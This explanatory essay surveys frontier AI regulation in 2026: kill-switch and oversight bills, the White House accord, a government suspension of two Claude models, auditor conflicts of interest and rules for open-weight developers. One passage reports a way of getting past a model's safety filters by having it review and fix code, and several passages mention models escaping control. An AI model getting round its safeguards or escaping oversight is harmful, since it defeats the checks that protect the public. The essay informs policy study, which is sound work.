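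The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that intrusion, has the same gap. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed down or shut down, but it covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

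Employees can fill some of these gaps if the law protects them. California forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on more general employment law, and volunteers on open projects are not covered because they are not employees. From 2028, Illinois will require anonymous channels and ban retaliation, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

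### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

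The companies agreed to a schedule on 3 December. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

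Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, but that will reveal little about safety. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also sets no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm for a few weeks of testing or by opening its records for a year. Readers should look for the auditor's contract terms, access and right to publish.

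Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so the accord covers some open-weight models during training. It includes no non-profits or Chinese developers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order did not give the government power to license models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. But that same month, the government used export controls to take two models off the market.

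On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) emphasises that the order did not require a general shutdown.

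According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's filters by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model, since no developer can make filters that nobody will ever get past.

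Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers".

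The order shows that an outsider can take a closed model off the market within hours, a power that no auditor has. It is much weaker evidence that doing so made anyone safer, because the government did not publish its reasons and Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling them mistaken. Without those reasons, outsiders also cannot easily rule out a political motive, since Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it supports a power to block unsafe releases if a law makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

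A similar order could bar an American company from publishing weights it has not yet released. Once people have downloaded the weights, the government faces the same problem as the developer.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the government legal power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

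| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| **Who tests the models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **Power over releases** | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers need approval before release | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

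All three would let states keep stronger laws. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Its sponsors' summary, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to do so, by which time the labs will have released several more generations of models.

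An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act placed more duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the July text required basic reports from anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needed an annual audit. A non-profit with a very large model would have had to disclose its risks but not pay for an auditor.

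### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed five rules for frontier labs. Labs would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, rather than Anthropic's 14, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

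David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

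In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and it gave the company's critics some grounds for suspicion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it had to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called its policies "sensible", but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. The draft would probably have ruled out an order like the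 one against Fable 5.

Amodei's November plan gives up some of those advantages. Under it, states could pass stricter rules, and a company that followed the federal ones would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one company that breaks its word can endanger the public.

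The claim that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors fits poorly with the framework behind its October draft. To fall under that framework, a developer had to build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a research budget above $1 billion. Sacks has a better case on China, since Amodei's proposed controls on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's cheapest rivals. But the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, who don't sell models, also want evaluators inside the labs and limits on the pace of AI development, so those two ideas don't depend on trusting Amodei.

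### Who pays the auditor

Most of these proposals rely on outside auditors. The company being audited usually pays them, so an auditor that reports a serious problem may lose a client.

Financial auditing has the same weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors may sell to their audit clients. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish those that break the rules.

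Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between a lab and an auditing firm. Parts of this reached Congress in a June draft called the Great American AI Act, under which a federal body would have licensed and overseen auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

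The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Anthropic's October draft would have let labs pay registered evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest form of bribery, but auditors would still want to be hired again. In a hypothetical example, an auditor earns $500,000 a year from each of ten labs and expects to keep every contract for five years. If a critical report would lose it one customer, honesty costs it $2.5 million. If an overseer would close the firm for hiding the problem, concealment puts $25 million at risk. Honesty is then more profitable only if the overseer catches more than one such case in ten.

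Disclosure helps readers allow for a conflict of interest but does not remove it. Even METR, which takes no fees, depends on the labs' goodwill for access. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. A regulator could, for example, fund them with a levy on every lab and assign the auditors itself, so that no lab chooses its own.

A researcher who tests a closed model for dangerous behaviour without being hired to do so may break the company's terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, legal protections for good-faith research that follows agreed practices. They want these to be narrow enough that careless testers remain liable for harm. People who test downloaded weights don't risk losing an account, but they may still need protection if their work involves illegal material, as the Stanford team's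 search of LAION-5B did.

### What fits an open project

Rules that apply before release suit open developers best, because the developer can still be identified and located, and it holds the only copy of the model. Reflection AI, an American company that publishes weights, reported in November on tests of its model Beam for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026), outside evaluators took part, and Reflection rated the added risk "limited" in all four categories it assessed. Reflection's safety framework allows it to withhold a model if the risks are severe and irreversible. An auditor could check all of this before release, much as it would at a closed lab.

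Duties that apply after release, such as reporting incidents or shutting a model down, are poorly suited to open models because the developer no longer controls the copies. The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted sample legislation under which anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of the new version. Ball's rule would hold the person who removed the safeguards responsible, but a regulator would have to find that person first. It could also burden a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, unless the law exempted low-risk changes. Foreign developers may ignore an American or European order if they have no staff or assets there. Regulators could instead pressure the sites that host the models, though a banned file can soon reappear elsewhere.

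The other difficulty is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 11% to 22% of what Ai2 spent on training the larger Olmo 3 model and less than 0.001% of Anthropic's revenue for a year. A law that required this audit of both would hardly affect Anthropic but could stop Ai2, a non-profit, from publishing its models. The current thresholds avoid this by exempting small developers, but those developers' models then go unexamined unless they volunteer. Governments could fill that gap by asking the public institutes that already test labs' models to examine open models for free before their release.
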